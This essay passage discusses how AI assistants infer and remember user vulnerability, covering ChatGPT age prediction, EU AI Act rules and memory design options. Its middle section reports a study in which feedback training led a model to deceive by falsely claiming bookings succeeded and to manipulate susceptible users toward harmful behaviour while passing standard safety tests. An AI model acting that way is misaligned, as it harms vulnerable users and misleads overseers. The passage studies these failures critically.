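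Users have more control over ChatGPT's prediction of their age than over a safety summary. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the account settings show whether ChatGPT treats the user as an adult. If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI tells them, and they can appeal by giving a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. Once they have verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

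Letting users correct an age estimate with a document resembles how some tutoring systems let a student challenge an estimate of their knowledge by taking a test. This works for age because a document can show the user's date of birth, but no document can prove that someone isn't in crisis.

The appeal process doesn't help with every error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in the teen version thought the identity check invaded their privacy. Teenagers misclassified as adults have little reason to report the mistake. The Decoder reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

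In the Common Sense Media tests, testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 prompts over a week. The prompts included hints about the user's age, such as middle-school homework, and later ones stated that the user was 13. One reply began "At 13", yet none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The model writing the answers had used the stated age, but the system that sets protections hadn't acted on it. Developers therefore need to check both whether a belief is right and whether it reaches every part of the product that should use it.

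### When training rewards exploiting people

An accurate belief about a user's vulnerability can be more dangerous than a wrong one if the assistant has learned to exploit vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

They trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users, in a cycle that could also run with real ones:

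1. The model talks with many users, some of whom describe a harmful temptation such as drug use.
2. Another model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. Training makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks with more users, and the cycle repeats.

In the therapy conversations, some users approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice. A short background description hinted at which kind of user the model was talking to, for example by implying that the person was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. A model could score highest by encouraging only the susceptible users, because encouraging everyone would lose approval from most users and encouraging nobody would miss some approval from the susceptible ones.

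Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible, so the effect didn't depend on that particular clue.

Common safety tests didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxic language. A test that gives every model the same general questions is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the behaviour. Even a test with a realistic mix of users could miss it, because a model that harmed every susceptible user and no one else would have an overall failure rate of only 2%, so developers need separate results for the users most likely to be at risk.

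The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate test, an assistant had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but when the training data was filtered, it learned to talk the user out of the trip instead.

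The experiment used small models and simulated users, and the researchers deliberately made some of those users reward harmful replies. It shows that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but it doesn't measure how common the behavior is in commercial assistants. Memory could, however, supply the same clues as the background descriptions in the experiment. An entry such as "relies on the assistant for emotional support" might help an assistant encourage the user to see friends, or help it learn which users will reward flattery. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about them as individuals.

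Later work has studied models that receive a profile without further training. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) proposes a way to find the cause. It compares the answers a model gives with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible from the user in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. If both profiles increase agreement equally, the model is reacting to having a profile at all. If only the user's own profile increases it, the model is adapting to the person, which would be more worrying for someone who is easy to influence.

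### What EU law forbids

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some exploitation of vulnerability since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(b), a system breaks the law if all of the following are true:

- It exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

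The ban doesn't stop an assistant from remembering a vulnerability or using it to protect someone. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, explains that exploitation means using a vulnerability in a way that harms the person. An assistant that remembered a user's gambling losses would be allowed to use that memory to warn them about an expensive loan, but using it to promote the loan might count as exploitation.

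A company can break this ban without intending to, because a practice's effect is enough to violate it. That matters for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which nobody had told to target anyone. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives a similar example under the neighbouring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a). A well-being chatbot would break that ban if it exploited users' weaknesses to push them into dangerous exercise and its provider had failed to take suitable precautions. The guidelines add that harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a child or a disabled person. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

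It is less clear whether the ban covers passing or emotional vulnerability. Someone desperate after a break-up may not be young, disabled or in an obviously "specific social situation". Galli and Novelli propose reading that phrase to include vulnerability arising from dealing with an AI system. Oxford University Press (2024) notes that other parts of the Act already link vulnerability to dependency, as with asylum seekers, who depend on the authorities' decisions. Until a court adopts such a reading, a user who depends emotionally on an assistant may have to rely on the ban on manipulation, which isn't limited to particular groups but applies only to manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that data-protection law, including its requirement to treat people fairly, also applies.

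### Four ways to handle the betting losses

An assistant has several options after the user's message of 3 March:

| Option | What the assistant keeps | What the user can see | What the user can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | No entry | Nothing, even if the model makes the inference again | Only the answer |
| Store a response preference | "Explain the full cost of a loan before comparing lenders" | The instruction | The instruction, but not the reason for it |
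| Store a dated flag | "Said on 3 March that they had lost rent money betting. Delete after 3 June." | The claim, source and expiry | Each of them |
| Ask first | Whatever the user agrees to | The question and any resulting entry | The belief, before the assistant stores it |

Storing nothing gives the best protection against leaks and lasting labels. Users lose little if the assistant can give everyone the safer answer. Any user who wants £500 by tonight could benefit from seeing the total repayment, so the assistant can include it without knowing about the betting. This won't work for every risk. If the assistant warned all users about eating disorders whenever they asked for a recipe, the warnings would be tiresome and people would soon ignore them.

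A response preference lets the assistant take extra care with one person without recording why. It is less embarrassing if someone else reads it, but it can hide a belief that the user would want to challenge. If the assistant took a joke about betting seriously, the user would see only an odd instruction about loans. The instruction could also outlast the problem, so it needs an expiry date as much as a flag does. This option works best when the user chooses the instruction. For example, a recovering gambler might ask the assistant never to suggest betting sites, and the assistant can comply without a diagnosis.

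The dated flag is the easiest to check, because it records what the user said instead of calling them a gambling addict. The assistant should renew it only if the user provides new evidence. Rereading the 3 March message in May doesn't count, and neither does a worried reply that the assistant wrote because of the flag. Developers should keep the flag out of advertising and any training that rewards user approval. They can test its effect by comparing answers with and without it. The flag is working as intended if it leads the assistant to explain the cost of a loan, but developers should remove it if it makes the assistant more flattering or more eager to prolong the conversation.

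Showing users a flag about their vulnerability also has risks. A controlling partner who checks the user's phone might find an entry about domestic abuse, and a user planning violence could delete a warning sign. For most subjects, including betting, these risks don't justify secrecy, and an assistant can let the user see and delete the entry.

Asking the user first avoids many of these problems. On 3 March, the assistant could offer to take the losses into account when the user asks about money, and explain that they can change their mind later. If the user refuses, the assistant shouldn't store that information, but the refusal doesn't prove that the user is safe.

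When a user says they are not struggling, the assistant should accept the answer without arguing, but stay alert to new signs during the conversation. In the crisis example, suppose the assistant gently asks all 670 flagged users whether they are struggling, and 60% of those in crisis say yes, along with 2% of the others (both rates are invented). About 118 people would say yes, and 92% of them would be in crisis. Of the 552 who said no, 13% would still be in crisis, more than six times the rate among all users.

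The hardest case is a safety summary about suicide or violence, where asking permission could defeat the purpose. A short expiry limits the damage from an error but doesn't give the user a chance to correct it. OpenAI could let users see their expired notes unless doing so would put someone in danger, and have outside clinicians check a sample of the notes it withholds. The clinicians could also check conversations that didn't produce a note, since reviewing the detector's 670 flags in the earlier example would not find the 20 people in crisis it missed.
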